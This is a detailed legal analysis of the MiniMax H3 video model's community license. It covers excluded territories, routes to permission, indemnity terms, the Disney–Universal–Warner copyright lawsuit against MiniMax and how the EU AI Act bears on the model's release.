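Section VI.4 makes the licensee and its users "entirely responsible" for Outputs and any later use of them. Under Section VI.3, the licensee must also defend and indemnify MiniMax against other people's claims arising from the licensee's use of H3. This means the licensee must take on the legal defense, pay the lawyers, and cover MiniMax's losses.

One of MiniMax's demonstration clips shows how a trademark claim could arise. According to Atlas Cloud, the request was for an animated web page for a running shoe, with a photograph of the shoe and a well-known sportswear site as a style guide. Nobody asked for a logo, but the clip shows the sportswear company's logo and product name legibly. If a studio published a similar clip made with the downloaded weights, the trademark's owner could sue the studio. If the owner also sued MiniMax, the studio might have to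 pay for MiniMax's defense.

The Toronto company faces more risk because it runs the model for thousands of customers. A claim over one customer's clip could count as a claim arising from the company's own use of H3. The company would need its customers to promise to reimburse it, and that promise is of little use if the customer can't pay.

On a natural reading of Section VI.3, this duty does not cover claims about what MiniMax did before any licensee downloaded the model. If a film company sued MiniMax for training H3 on its films, for example, MiniMax would bear the cost.

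The licensee gets no matching protection. Section VII.2 provides H3 "as is" and disclaims any warranty of title or noninfringement, so MiniMax does not promise that it holds all the rights in the model or that using it won't infringe someone else's. Customers of the hosted API have some protection because MiniMax conditionally promises in its platform terms to defend them against patent and copyright claims. A studio that runs the weights itself has to buy insurance or bear the risk, even if it never shows a clip outside Japan.

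## How can someone in an excluded territory get permission?

People in the four excluded territories have four lawful ways to use H3. They can apply to MiniMax for a formal license to run the weights, pay for hosted access, buy a commercial license from Comfy, or negotiate their own arrangement with MiniMax. Hosted access is the simplest option for anyone who only needs finished clips.

| Route | Who can use it | Published price | What it leaves out |
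|---|---|---|---|
| Formal license | People and organizations in the four territories | None | Public terms; a clear answer on commercial use |
| Hosted API | Customers anywhere, according to MiniMax | $0.14 per second of video through Atlas Cloud | The weights; confidentiality for unreleased material |
| Comfy license | Businesses that run H3 on their own hardware | From $5,000 a month | Platforms that sell access to H3 |
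| Negotiated arrangement | Mainly large companies and unusual projects | None | Public terms |

### The formal license

The License Q&A links to an application form on Feishu, a Chinese office-software service. MiniMax writes there that it may authorize an applicant after reviewing the planned deployment and confirming that suitable safeguards are in place. 박, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that MiniMax considers the developer's purpose, method of distribution, compliance system and safeguards.

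MiniMax may grant access without such a review. When a developer asked what a hobbyist would need to demonstrate, a MiniMax representative replied, "apply will auto get access". Atlas Cloud identifies the representative as MiniMax's developer-relations lead and concludes that the form is effectively self-serve. In a review, a studio in Seoul might have to explain how it prevents its staff from making clips of real people without their consent, and someone at MiniMax would have to decide whether that was good enough.

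The promised review is inconsistent with the automatic approval. In another statement in the thread, MiniMax offers licenses to applicants who "commit to implementing" strong compliance controls that meet local legal standards. This fits automatic approval better, because an applicant could make that commitment on the form and MiniMax could then issue the license without checking anything.

The representative's remark is the most direct evidence of how MiniMax handled applications in early August, but it is a single informal line, and nobody in the thread describes what they received after applying. MiniMax may treat companies differently from hobbyists, or may have become stricter since.

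Applicants should therefore wait for a written reply before they run the model. Anyone can already download the files, but applicants need a document that names them as the licensee and states where they may run H3 and show its clips. A London studio, for example, should check that permission to run the model in the United Kingdom also lets it show the results in New York.

#### Applicants without a company

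The form has a mandatory "Company Name" field for the full legal name of the applicant's company. One developer asked what a person without a company should enter to get MiniMax's authorization as an individual. According to Atlas Cloud, the developer-relations lead answered that they could enter "Personal/None".

That gets the applicant past the field, but it does not fully settle who holds the license. This must be clear for the license to be useful in a dispute, so an independent developer should make sure that MiniMax's reply includes their own name.

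#### Cost and commercial use

MiniMax mentions no fee for the formal license in the Q&A and does not say whether the license covers commercial work. For a small business, a lot of money depends on whether commercial use is allowed.

Suppose the Chicago agency earns $3 million a year. If the formal license extends the Community License to the United States, the agency can use H3 commercially without paying, because its revenue is below the $20 million limit. If the formal license covers only noncommercial use, the agency has to buy a commercial license as well, and the cheapest one Comfy advertises costs $60,000 a year.

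MiniMax's invitation to "organizations" suggests it expected businesses to use the form. But it wrote that invitation before Comfy began selling licenses, and the thread contains no later guidance on how the form relates to those licenses. The agency should describe its client work in the application and ask for a reply that addresses it.

### Hosted access

MiniMax promises in the Q&A to keep the API available globally, so a customer in Berlin needs no formal license to use it.

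The contract gives customers less certainty than the Q&A. Under MiniMax's general terms, updated on April 15, 2026, access to a service may depend on "geographic availability", and MiniMax may suspend or discontinue services. The terms for each product prevail if they conflict with the general terms. A studio planning a year of work around the API should therefore check the platform terms for any commitment to keep the service running in its country.

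The platform terms took effect on March 30, 2026, four months before H3 came out. Atlas Cloud notes that they let customers select the United States as a service region, with exclusions for data covered by ITAR, the American export rules for military technology, and HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. These exclusions suggest that MiniMax accepts American customers.

#### Ownership and reuse of material

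Atlas Cloud quotes the platform terms as saying that customers "retain" ownership of what they submit and what the service generates, but the same clause allows MiniMax to use both to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. That wording is broad enough to cover training future models. An agency that uploads photographs of an unannounced phone may therefore break its confidentiality agreement with the phone's maker, even if nobody outside MiniMax sees them. Atlas Cloud quotes no opt-out. The agency could ask for one in a separate contract, or use stand-in pictures until the phone is public.

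#### Defense against copyright claims

MiniMax's promise to defend API customers against patent and copyright claims includes paying the resulting judgment or settlement, up to a limit. According to Atlas Cloud, the customer must:

- notify MiniMax promptly;
- give MiniMax sole control of the defense;
- help with the case;
- be up to date with its payments;
- have used the service within the agreed scope.

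The exceptions remove much of the protection. MiniMax does not cover claims arising from the customer's own data, from combining the service with something MiniMax did not supply, or from continuing after a notice to stop. H3 is designed to work from reference pictures, clips and recordings, so many copyright disputes could involve material the customer uploaded. If an agency submits a film still and the generated clip resembles the film too closely, MiniMax could reasonably refuse to pay.

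It is also unclear whether the promise covers a finished advertisement. The quoted wording concerns claims about the customer's use of the platform, and MiniMax could argue that broadcasting a clip months later is not use of the platform. The promise does not cover trademark claims or claims over a person's likeness. An advertiser with a valuable campaign would want its own insurance.

#### Other hosted services

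MiniMax's defense promise may not cover customers who buy H3 through another company. Atlas Cloud charges $0.14 per second, including for 2K video, and says MiniMax's direct price is slightly lower. At Atlas Cloud's price, an agency that makes twenty attempts at each of five 15-second advertisements pays $210.

Comfy runs H3 on its hosted service, Comfy Cloud. Comfy says a subscription includes commercial rights to the clips, so subscribers don't need the separate license it sells for local use. The cheapest plan on Comfy's *Pricing* page costs $20 a month, and the $35 plan lets customers import their own models and LoRAs. Both include a limited amount of processing time. Comfy estimates how many clips that time will produce with Wan 2.2, a different video model, so its estimates are a poor guide to the cost of H3.

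The $35 plan gives customers some benefits of self-hosting, such as using a LoRA that keeps a character's face consistent, but training that LoRA on a computer in Chicago would still require permission to run the weights there.

### Comfy's commercial licenses

Comfy began selling licenses for H3 in August 2026. ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy Is Now the Official Reseller of MiniMax H3 Commercial Licenses* (2026) reported the deal on August 30. The licenses are for businesses that run H3 on their own hardware, and they also cover MiniMax's audio and music models.

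| | Professional | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Price | From $5,000 a month | By negotiation |
| Video included | About 46,250 seconds | By negotiation |
| Each further second | $0.036 | By negotiation |
| Users | Up to 10 | No limit |
| Commitment | Monthly | At least 12 months |

These figures come from Comfy's pricing page. Its help page, last updated on September 1, says there is no public rate card, so Comfy may have published the prices later. The help page also says the Enterprise license includes the undistilled weights, but the pricing page mentions only "open weights" and their updates. A buyer who needs the undistilled weights should make sure the contract lists them.

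Both licenses allow fine-tuning and client work. Comfy excludes businesses that resell or sublicense the model, run a model marketplace, combine several companies' APIs, route requests between models, or offer "inference-as-a-service", which means running H3 for paying customers. A film studio in Los Angeles can buy a license from Comfy for its own productions, but a startup there that wants to put H3 in a video app for the public has to ask MiniMax for one.

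#### When a license is worth the price

The Professional license is unusual because the customer pays by the second for video made on its own machines. Comfy does not explain on its pricing page how it counts those seconds or whether it includes failed attempts.

At Atlas Cloud's price, $5,000 buys nearly ten hours of video, compared with almost 13 hours under the Professional license. The license is much cheaper at higher volumes. A studio that generates 20 hours in a month would pay about $5,900 for the license or about $10,100 to Atlas Cloud. With the license, the studio also has to pay for its own processors and electricity, and the public weights produce only 768-pixel video.

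Most agencies will save money with a Comfy license only if they generate video all day. A better reason for them to buy one is to keep unreleased footage in-house or to train H3 on their own characters.

#### Whether the license covers the four territories

Comfy describes its licenses as "available globally" and tells buyers that everything they generate is theirs "to use, sell, and ship". It doesn't mention the Excluded Territories in its announcement, on its help page or on its pricing page.

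"Available globally" most naturally means that an American business can buy a license from Comfy and use H3 in the United States. The license would be nearly worthless to the Chicago agency if it could not run the model in its own office. Still, the phrase could describe where Comfy sells the license instead of where the customer may use it. MiniMax has also said that licensees in the four territories must commit to safeguards, and Comfy does not mention this commitment on its pages. Before paying, the agency should ask for a sentence in the contract that permits it both to run H3 and to show the resulting clips in the territories where it does business.

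#### Who has to buy one

Comfy's rule that all local commercial use needs a paid license conflicts with the Community License's revenue threshold. *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* (江, 2026), a Chinese news report from November, supports the threshold. It says that eligible users in the Applicable Territory can use H3 for free for research and business, and it gives the same $20 million limit. The report appeared more than two months after Comfy's announcement, so MiniMax is unlikely to have withdrawn free commercial use in the meantime. Comfy's rule is therefore too broad for small companies in places like Tokyo or Toronto.

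Small companies in the four territories still need separate permission, from either Comfy or MiniMax.

Comfy's account is also misleading for hobbyists. ComfyUI Wiki repeats Comfy's message that noncommercial users can keep downloading and running the weights for free. That is true in Canada, but not in the United States, which the license excludes. Comfy does not sell a noncommercial license, so MiniMax's form is the only published way for a hobbyist in the United States to get permission to run the model at home.

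### Negotiated arrangements

A company can negotiate with MiniMax if the standard routes do not offer what it needs. The startup with the video app could do this, as could a large broadcaster that wants a customized model. 江 suggests that large companies may also want technical support, help with installation and the assurance of a long-term relationship. MiniMax has not published prices for such agreements.

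Two American projects released modified versions of H3 in late October 2026, and reports about them give some idea of how to get permission. 东方财富网's *一周两项开源成果，英伟达、Pika接连“深挖”MiniMaxH3*, an investor column dated November 1, describes both projects.

Researchers from Nvidia and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Open-H3-Regenerate-2K on October 28. It remakes low-resolution clips at 2K or 4K, so people can do on their own hardware what MiniMax's unreleased 2K module does on the company's servers. The team left H3's weights unchanged and trained a LoRA to add detail. On one Nvidia B200 processor, enlarging, refining and decoding a clip of about five seconds took 22.45 seconds, down from 87.26 before the team optimized the process.

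Pika, an American company that makes AI video tools, published Pika H3 Flex two days later. Pika trained H3 further on its own video and audio, then trained it to produce a clip in six steps instead of 50. It released the result as two add-ons, one that takes text or first and last frames as input and one that takes reference material.

#### What the reports establish about permission

江 states that the Nvidia-related project involves authorization from MiniMax and describes the cooperation as a licensing arrangement. This is the clearest public evidence that MiniMax has authorized work by a team from an Excluded Territory. But the article doesn't quote a contract or a statement from either company, and it doesn't say who holds the license, what it cost, or whether it covers anything beyond this project.

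The evidence about Pika is weaker. The headline refers to Silicon Valley companies approaching MiniMax about licensing, and the text says that "Nvidia and other" projects involve authorization. That phrase may include Pika, but 江 never explicitly says that Pika has a license. Pika would have needed one to train H3 in the United States, but that does not show that it got one. 东方财富网 does not discuss authorization for either project.

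#### What other people may do with the new models

Neither report names the license under which the Nvidia team and Pika published their files. Both releases are add-ons, so whatever license covers them, someone in Boston still needs MiniMax's permission to run H3 itself.

Another developer, videorebirth, names the Community License on the page for *hyperflow*, its add-on that lets H3 generate clips in fewer steps, and warns that use in the four territories requires "MiniMax's separate authorization".

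MiniMax may have allowed the Nvidia team to pass on wider rights, including the right to run H3 itself in the United States, but neither report mentions such a term. Unless the published license contains one, the team's permission covers only the team, and a studio in Boston that wants to use Open-H3-Regenerate-2K needs its own license for H3.

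## What reasons did MiniMax give, and how does the Hollywood lawsuit bear on them?

MiniMax said it excluded the four places because their rules for AI video are unsettled and because it is fighting a copyright lawsuit in the United States. Three Hollywood studios brought that lawsuit in September 2025, and one of the defendants is Nanonoble, which Atlas Cloud identifies as H3's licensor. The suit is a believable reason to be careful with American users, but it doesn't fully explain the restriction, which leaves the API open to American customers and doesn't stop anyone in the country from downloading the weights.

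### The argument about control

MiniMax's general argument in the License Q&A is that it loses control of a model once people can download it. On its own servers, it can guard against misuse involving minors and take steps to protect copyright. It describes its main concern as "the ability to control compliance after open weights leave our infrastructure".

The company also argues that the rules for video models are more complex and change faster than those for models that write text or code, especially the rules on people's likenesses and copyright.

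According to the Q&A, MiniMax could either wait until the law was clear everywhere, which might take a long time, or release H3 now in some places and add others later. It chose the limited release and said the limit means "not yet", not "not ever".

MiniMax could also have published the weights worldwide and left users responsible for following local law, or released them only to people it had approved, which would have given it more control than a contract term does. The Q&A doesn't explain why MiniMax rejected these options. One commenter in the thread pointed out that nothing stops people in the four territories from downloading H3, and predicted that only companies would obey the limit.

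MiniMax also gave no date for its "not yet." It promises to keep reviewing the law, but when a developer asked for a realistic timeline, its representative replied with a link to the application form. The four territories were still excluded in November, when MiniMax released H3-Image with the same restriction.

### Regulation or litigation?

MiniMax's statements give different weight to regulation and copyright litigation. The Q&A puts regulation first for all four excluded places. For the United States, it calls AI regulation "a rapidly changing landscape" and then adds that MiniMax is "also" involved in copyright proceedings over AI video.

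Ryan Lee, who leads MiniMax's work with outside developers, said on X that the US restriction was due to the lawsuit with the Hollywood studios, according to 快科技's August 3 report. A statement in the Q&A thread also says the US exclusion "stems from" that litigation, and it attributes the exclusion of the EU, the UK and South Korea to changing rules on AI video.

The lawsuit and regulation could both be reasons for the exclusion. A settlement or a final judgment could remove the first reason, but MiniMax could win in court and still bar Americans from using the weights because of regulation. The company hasn't promised to lift the exclusion when the case ends.

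Lee's version is more specific, and readers can check it against court records. It also draws attention to an accusation of piracy, which a company would not normally do without cause. But it lets MiniMax shift the blame. 快科技 concluded that the problem was America's own fault because American companies had brought the suit.

The lawsuit can help explain only the exclusion of the United States. The studios are suing under US copyright law, and MiniMax does not link the case to the other three territories.

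### The studios' case

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) in the federal court for the Central District of California. The original complaint, dated September 16, 2025, concerns Hailuo AI, MiniMax's website and app for making images and short videos. It does not cover H3, which did not yet exist.

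The studios sued MiniMax, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology (SXJT) and Nanonoble. They were unsure whether MiniMax was a separate company or part of SXJT. Their evidence against Nanonoble is that Apple's App Store listed it as the developer of the Hailuo app, that it received subscription payments and that it applied for US trademarks on the name "Hailuo". They did not sue MiniMax Group Inc., the Cayman Islands company whose shares trade in Hong Kong.

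#### Direct infringement

The main claim is that MiniMax itself infringed the studios' copyrights, both in training Hailuo AI and in generating clips for customers.

MiniMax has not disclosed how it trained the model, so the studios infer from the clips that it used their works. They believe it downloaded their films and shows, converted the files to a common format and trained on them, making new copies in the process. They also argue that the finished model "embodies 'copies'" of their works, since it can reproduce the characters on request. This theory matters for H3 because, if it is correct, anyone who distributes a model's weights would also be distributing copies of the films.

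The studios compared Hailuo's clips side by side with the original characters. A request for "The Boss Baby" produced the character from the Universal film. They also say the clips often contained costumes, backgrounds and other details the user had not requested.

#### Responsibility for what users do

MiniMax could answer that its customers make the infringing clips. The studios therefore also claim that MiniMax is liable for its customers' infringement.

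One version of this claim is vicarious liability, which applies to someone who can control another person's infringement and profits directly from it. The studios point out that MiniMax could block customers and rewrite their prompts, and that it sold subscriptions. Hailuo already blocked requests for violence and nudity, so in their view it could have blocked requests for Spider-Man too.

The other version is contributory liability, which here means encouraging customers to infringe. MiniMax advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The studios found Batman, Shrek and the Minions in videos on its official Instagram account. A paid partner's video showed viewers how to type a request for Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park, then showed the result.

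#### What the studios want

The studios are asking for compensation for their losses and for MiniMax's profits, or instead for statutory damages, which are fixed by law and do not require proof of loss. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 for each work if the infringement was willful. To show that it was, the studios cite a letter their lawyers sent on August 27, 2025, listing dozens of characters. They allege that MiniMax gave no substantive reply and continued infringing.

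The studios also want an injunction, a court order that would bar MiniMax from copying or distributing their works, or from offering Hailuo AI "without appropriate copyright protection measures". It would also bind MiniMax's agents and anyone acting in concert with the company, so MiniMax could not avoid it by moving the product to another subsidiary.

MiniMax denied the accusations in its filing for a Hong Kong share listing, according to MLex's *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (December 2025).

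### The refusal to dismiss

The case began slowly because the defendants were abroad. In December 2025, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. asked the studios why the case should continue when they had not yet formally delivered the complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), they replied that the usual 90-day deadline doesn't apply to foreign defendants.

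SXJT and Nanonoble later asked Judge Blumenfeld to dismiss the case. The judge refused on May 22, 2026, ten weeks before MiniMax announced H3. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the studios "plausibly allege" widespread and intentional infringement. The judge did not find that MiniMax infringed, since at this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim.

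Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a law firm's summary of the order, sets out the reasoning:

- **Authority over a Chinese company.** SXJT had applied to register MINIMAX as a trademark in the United States. The judge considered this enough contact with the country for the case to go ahead.
- **Copyright in characters.** The defendants argued that the studios had not shown they owned registered copyrights in the characters themselves, separate from the films. The judge answered that copyright also protects "sufficiently distinctive" characters within a work.
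- **Training and clips.** The studios' lawyers had generated sample clips, and these plausibly showed that Hailuo readily produces infringing images. The studios had also alleged that MiniMax trained on their works.
- **Encouragement.** MiniMax's advertising with the studios' characters was enough to support the contributory claim.

The order includes one of the disputed images, which shows the Star Wars robots R2-D2 and C-3PO, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026).

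According to AI Law Wiki's *Disney Enterprises v MiniMax*, Nanonoble argued that the training took place in China, beyond the reach of US copyright law, a defense especially relevant to H3. The site's account contains some errors, such as omitting Universal from the plaintiffs, but the argument is common in such cases. Loeb & Loeb does not report a ruling on it, so the defendants may raise it again.

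By early December 2026, there was no report of a judgment, a settlement or a trial date.

### How licensing Americans could add to the risk

No court has ruled on H3, so its effect on the case can only be inferred from the claims about Hailuo AI. Based on those claims, a license for Americans would hurt MiniMax's position in some ways and help it in others.

| Legal question | H3 on MiniMax's servers | Weights licensed to Americans |
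|---|---|---|
| Who generates an infringing clip? | MiniMax, at a customer's request | The American user |
| Does MiniMax distribute the model? | No, customers receive only clips | Yes, and the model may itself count as a copy |
| Can MiniMax control what users make? | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Could MiniMax obey an order to add safeguards? | Yes | Only for future downloads |

#### Distribution

Copyright owners have the exclusive right to distribute copies of their works. If a court accepted that H3 contains copies of films, every American download could count as an infringing copy, even if the user only made clips of mountain lakes. The hosted service avoids this particular claim.

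The studios would still have to prove that MiniMax trained H3 on their works and that the weights legally count as copies. The May ruling allowed the claims about Hailuo to proceed, but it didn't decide whether any model's weights are copies.

A license for Americans could also weaken the defense that the training took place in China. If developers in California copied the weights onto their own computers with MiniMax's permission, the studios could point to copying inside the United States.

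#### Liability for users

Releasing the weights carries less risk of vicarious liability for MiniMax than running the hosted service. The studios base their vicarious liability claim on MiniMax's power to block customers and on its subscription income. MiniMax can't see what a hobbyist in Ohio generates at home, and under a free license it would earn nothing directly from that use.

Contributory liability depends more on what MiniMax encourages. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Midjourney, an American company known for its AI image generator, is also being sued by the studios and wants to use that ruling to narrow the case. The studios argue that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

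Under that approach, letting Americans use H3 might not be enough to make MiniMax liable, especially since the license forbids infringing other people's intellectual property. The exclusion would still be useful evidence that MiniMax told Americans not to run the weights at all, which makes it harder to argue that the company encouraged them to make Spider-Man videos. But the exclusion would not undo the effect of advertisements that feature the studios' characters.

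#### Damages

In an article about the filing, Zhang (2025) estimated that MiniMax could owe hundreds of millions of dollars. At the maximum rate, damages would reach $100 million if a court found that MiniMax had willfully infringed 667 works. The studios' catalogs are large enough to make that possible, but courts often award less than the maximum.

A sum of that size would hurt MiniMax but not necessarily ruin it. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a cash balance of $1.32 billion and a half-year loss of $358 million. The company also earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China, so it cannot simply ignore foreign courts.

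In the same announcement, MiniMax states that "the Company" had no material contingent liabilities, meaning possible debts that depend on a future event such as losing a lawsuit. This is at most weak evidence that management wasn't very worried about the case, because the announcement defines "the Company" as the Cayman Islands parent, which the studios did not sue, and the statement is as of June 30, before H3 came out.

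US law sets statutory damages per work in a lawsuit, however many copies the defendant made, so licensing H3 to Americans would not increase them with every download. The greater risk is that the studios could cite the US release as further evidence of willfulness. A finding of willfulness raises the maximum from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. The studios could also bring a separate case over H3 and seek new damages for the same films.

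#### An injunction

MiniMax's explanation is strongest on this point. If the court ordered MiniMax to add copyright safeguards, it could update the filters on its servers within days, and every API customer would get the new version. It could not update a copy that an American studio had already downloaded. MiniMax could obey an order to stop distributing the files by taking them down, but existing copies would still work.

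That is a practical reason to treat the two products differently while the case is undecided. It also fits the Q&A's argument about control better than it fits a general fear of being sued.

### The open API and the American website

The studios sued over a hosted service, yet MiniMax sells American users access to its API and promises, with many exceptions, to defend API customers against copyright claims. If the lawsuit had made MiniMax want to avoid American users altogether, it would have closed the API to them first.

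MiniMax responds that the API has safeguards. The model card describes screening for infringing content, which the studios accused Hailuo AI of lacking in 2025. MiniMax has not published test results, so it is hard to judge how well the screening works. If the API can still generate characters such as Darth Vader, it exposes MiniMax to the claims that the judge has already allowed.

The download page is a bigger problem for the explanation. It is on Hugging Face, an American site, and people in the United States can download the weights without applying for access. If the weights are infringing copies, MiniMax may have distributed them to Americans even though the license excludes the United States.

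The studios already allege that MiniMax used Cloudflare, an American company that stores website files close to the people who view them, to keep infringing Hailuo clips on servers in the United States. They could make a similar argument about model files on Hugging Face if those are on American servers.

The exclusion probably does little to keep MiniMax out of American courts either. The judge based jurisdiction over SXJT on its trademark application, which is unrelated to where people may run H3. In a new case about the weights alone, MiniMax could argue that it never aimed them at Americans, but the studios would cite the download page.

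MiniMax also invites Americans to apply for permission, and Comfy advertises its commercial licenses as available globally. This suggests that MiniMax probably does not consider all American use of the weights an unacceptable legal risk.

These routes make more sense if MiniMax wants Americans to accept responsibility before they use H3. An applicant has to promise safeguards that comply with US law, and MiniMax can then blame a named licensee if something goes wrong. 快科技 read the policy this way in August, when it told readers that Americans could use the model if they took responsibility themselves. The promise would give MiniMax some evidence of good faith, but it would not bind the studios, who could still sue MiniMax over a clip the licensee made.

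## Which rules in the EU, the UK and South Korea could explain their exclusion?

The Hollywood lawsuit can explain only the exclusion of the United States. For the other three places, MiniMax points to rules on likeness, copyright, content safety and responsible deployment. It names only one law in the License Q&A, the EU AI Act, and doesn't cite a particular article.

Some rules fit this explanation, especially a new EU ban on AI systems that can easily make sexual images of real people. But many of the duties already apply to MiniMax because it sells API access in all three places, so withholding the weights spares it fewer of them than the Q&A suggests.

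### The EU AI Act

The AI Act separates models from systems. H3-Base is a model, and MiniMax's hosted service, with its interface and filters, is a system. A "provider" is whoever develops either one and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A "deployer" is someone who uses a system professionally, so a hobbyist who runs H3 at home is not a deployer.

Four parts of the Act matter most for H3, and all of them applied by early December 2026.

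| Rule | Who must follow it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data (Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on generated video (Article 50) | Providers of systems | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market |
| Disclosure of deepfakes (Article 50) | Professional users | August 2, 2026 |
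| Ban on generating sexual images without consent, or child abuse material (Article 5) | Providers and professional users | December 2, 2026 |

The December dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal a week before MiniMax announced H3. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as certain biometric tools, to December 2027 or later, but that makes little difference to an ordinary video generator.

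The Community License is dated August 2, 2026, the day the labeling duties and the Commission's power to fine model providers took effect. This could be a coincidence, since MiniMax had already promised to release the weights within days. Either way, MiniMax was finishing its license just as the legal risk in Europe rose.

### Does H3 count as a general-purpose model?

Article 53 applies only to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images from text or video from text.

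H3 generates video from text, so only the amount of training is in doubt. Outsiders have to estimate it. A common formula multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide training material, and then by six. With 33 billion weights, H3 would pass the threshold at about 505 billion tokens:

6 × 33 billion × 505 billion ≈ 10²³

Without the 13 billion weights that developers can leave out, the threshold would be about 830 billion tokens. Video takes many tokens. If an average training clip came to 50,000, MiniMax would have needed 10 to 17 million clips to reach the threshold, which is plausible for a model that competes with the best in the world. H3 therefore very probably exceeds it.

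The European Commission's guidelines make an exception for models that pass the numerical test but perform only a narrow task, such as enlarging pictures or filling in damaged areas. H3 creates and edits many kinds of video with sound, so the exception doesn't apply. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A second threshold, 10²⁵ operations, brings heavier duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks". H3 would reach it only if it was trained on around 50 trillion tokens, which is much less likely.

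### Copyright and training data

The provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training material, keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

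Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

H3 would not qualify for this relief even if MiniMax deleted the list of excluded territories. MiniMax requires large companies to get separate authorization, and the European Commission rejects licenses that require separate commercial permission for specific uses or charge for use "over a certain scale". The Commission also expects anyone interested to be able to get the model, without unfair discrimination based on their country of origin.

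MiniMax has a particular reason to dislike the training summary, because it could help the Hollywood studios, which have had to infer MiniMax's training data from its clips. However, a summary doesn't have to list every film.

The European Commission counts a model as being on the EU market once a provider offers it there through an API. If H3 is a general-purpose model and customers in the EU can pay to use it, MiniMax must already have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and provide documentation, even if it withholds the weights.

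MiniMax knows about these duties. Its *Terms & Policy* page includes a training summary for M3, another of its models, to support customers who want to use M3 in the EU. On August 1, two days before the H3 weights came out, M3 was the only model on that page, though MiniMax may have added H3 later. MiniMax was willing to do this paperwork for at least one model, so the paperwork alone is a weak reason to exclude Europe.

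The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of MiniMax's 2025 revenue is about $2.4 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, roughly a fifth of that year's revenue.

The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model from the market. As with an American injunction, MiniMax could comply with such an order for its API but not for copies that people had already downloaded, so releasing the weights adds to the risk under Article 53.

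### Who becomes the provider when a developer excludes the EU?

The Commission's guidelines also give developers a reason to write an exclusion into a license. If a company in Toronto downloads a model, builds it into a video app and sells the app in Berlin, the original developer normally becomes the model's provider in the EU, even if it never dealt with a European customer.

If the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products intended for the EU, the Toronto company becomes the provider instead and has to meet the duties itself. It would need to write a training summary for a model it did not train, using only the information that the original developer chose to share.

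Section V.4 of the Community License fits this exception closely and is similar to what a lawyer would write to use it. It forbids licensees to use or distribute H3 in the EU, whether as bare weights or inside an app.

However, MiniMax has not kept H3 out of the EU. The European Commission describes an exclusion of "the model", while MiniMax excludes only the downloaded copy. It sells access to H3 through its API and invites Europeans to apply for a formal license. A regulator could reasonably conclude that MiniMax had already put H3 on the EU market and could not pass its duties to the Toronto company.

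MiniMax could reply that the hosted product and the download are different, because the public weights lack two of the three modules and were distilled to run faster. That might persuade a regulator to treat the two as separate models, but the Commission's guidelines don't settle whether they are. The exception is a good explanation for why MiniMax wrote its license this way, but much weaker evidence that the license protects the company.

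The exclusion could also matter for fine-tuned versions. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change is significant, and suggests a threshold of one-third of the original training computation. Almost no hobbyist's LoRA would come close to that threshold. Without the exclusion, MiniMax would therefore remain the provider of the base model for thousands of European variants, although Article 53 would not make it responsible for every clip they produced.

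### Labels on generated video

Article 50 fits MiniMax's argument about control better. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that providers of video-generating systems must mark their output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificial. MiniMax can add this mark on its own servers before a customer receives the clip, but someone who self-hosts H3 controls the software that writes the file and may be able to turn the mark off.

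An open-source license would not exempt H3 from Articles 5 and 50 of the Act, although the Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its other rules.

The deadline for this duty depends on the release date. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply, while later ones had to comply immediately, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a law firm's summary. If Europeans could use the hosted version of H3 on July 31, MiniMax had four months to add marks to its clips. The weights came out on August 3, two days too late for a new system to get the extra time.

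MiniMax may not have had to mark clips made with the downloaded model, because Article 50 applies to systems and H3-Base is a model. A Berlin company that built a video app around H3-Base would be the app's provider and would have to add the marks. But MiniMax also published software for running H3, and a regulator might treat the weights and software together as a system. Excluding the EU makes a dispute over this less likely. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the same maximum fine for Article 50 as for Article 53.

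People who publish deepfakes made with H3 have a separate duty to disclose that the content is artificial. This applies, for example, to an advertising agency that publishes a realistic fake video of an actor praising a car, whether it uses the API or the weights. For obviously artistic or fictional work, the disclosure can be made in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment, according to the European Commission's *Article 50* page. Publishing the weights does not make MiniMax responsible for the agency's disclosure, so the exclusion does not relieve MiniMax of any duty here.

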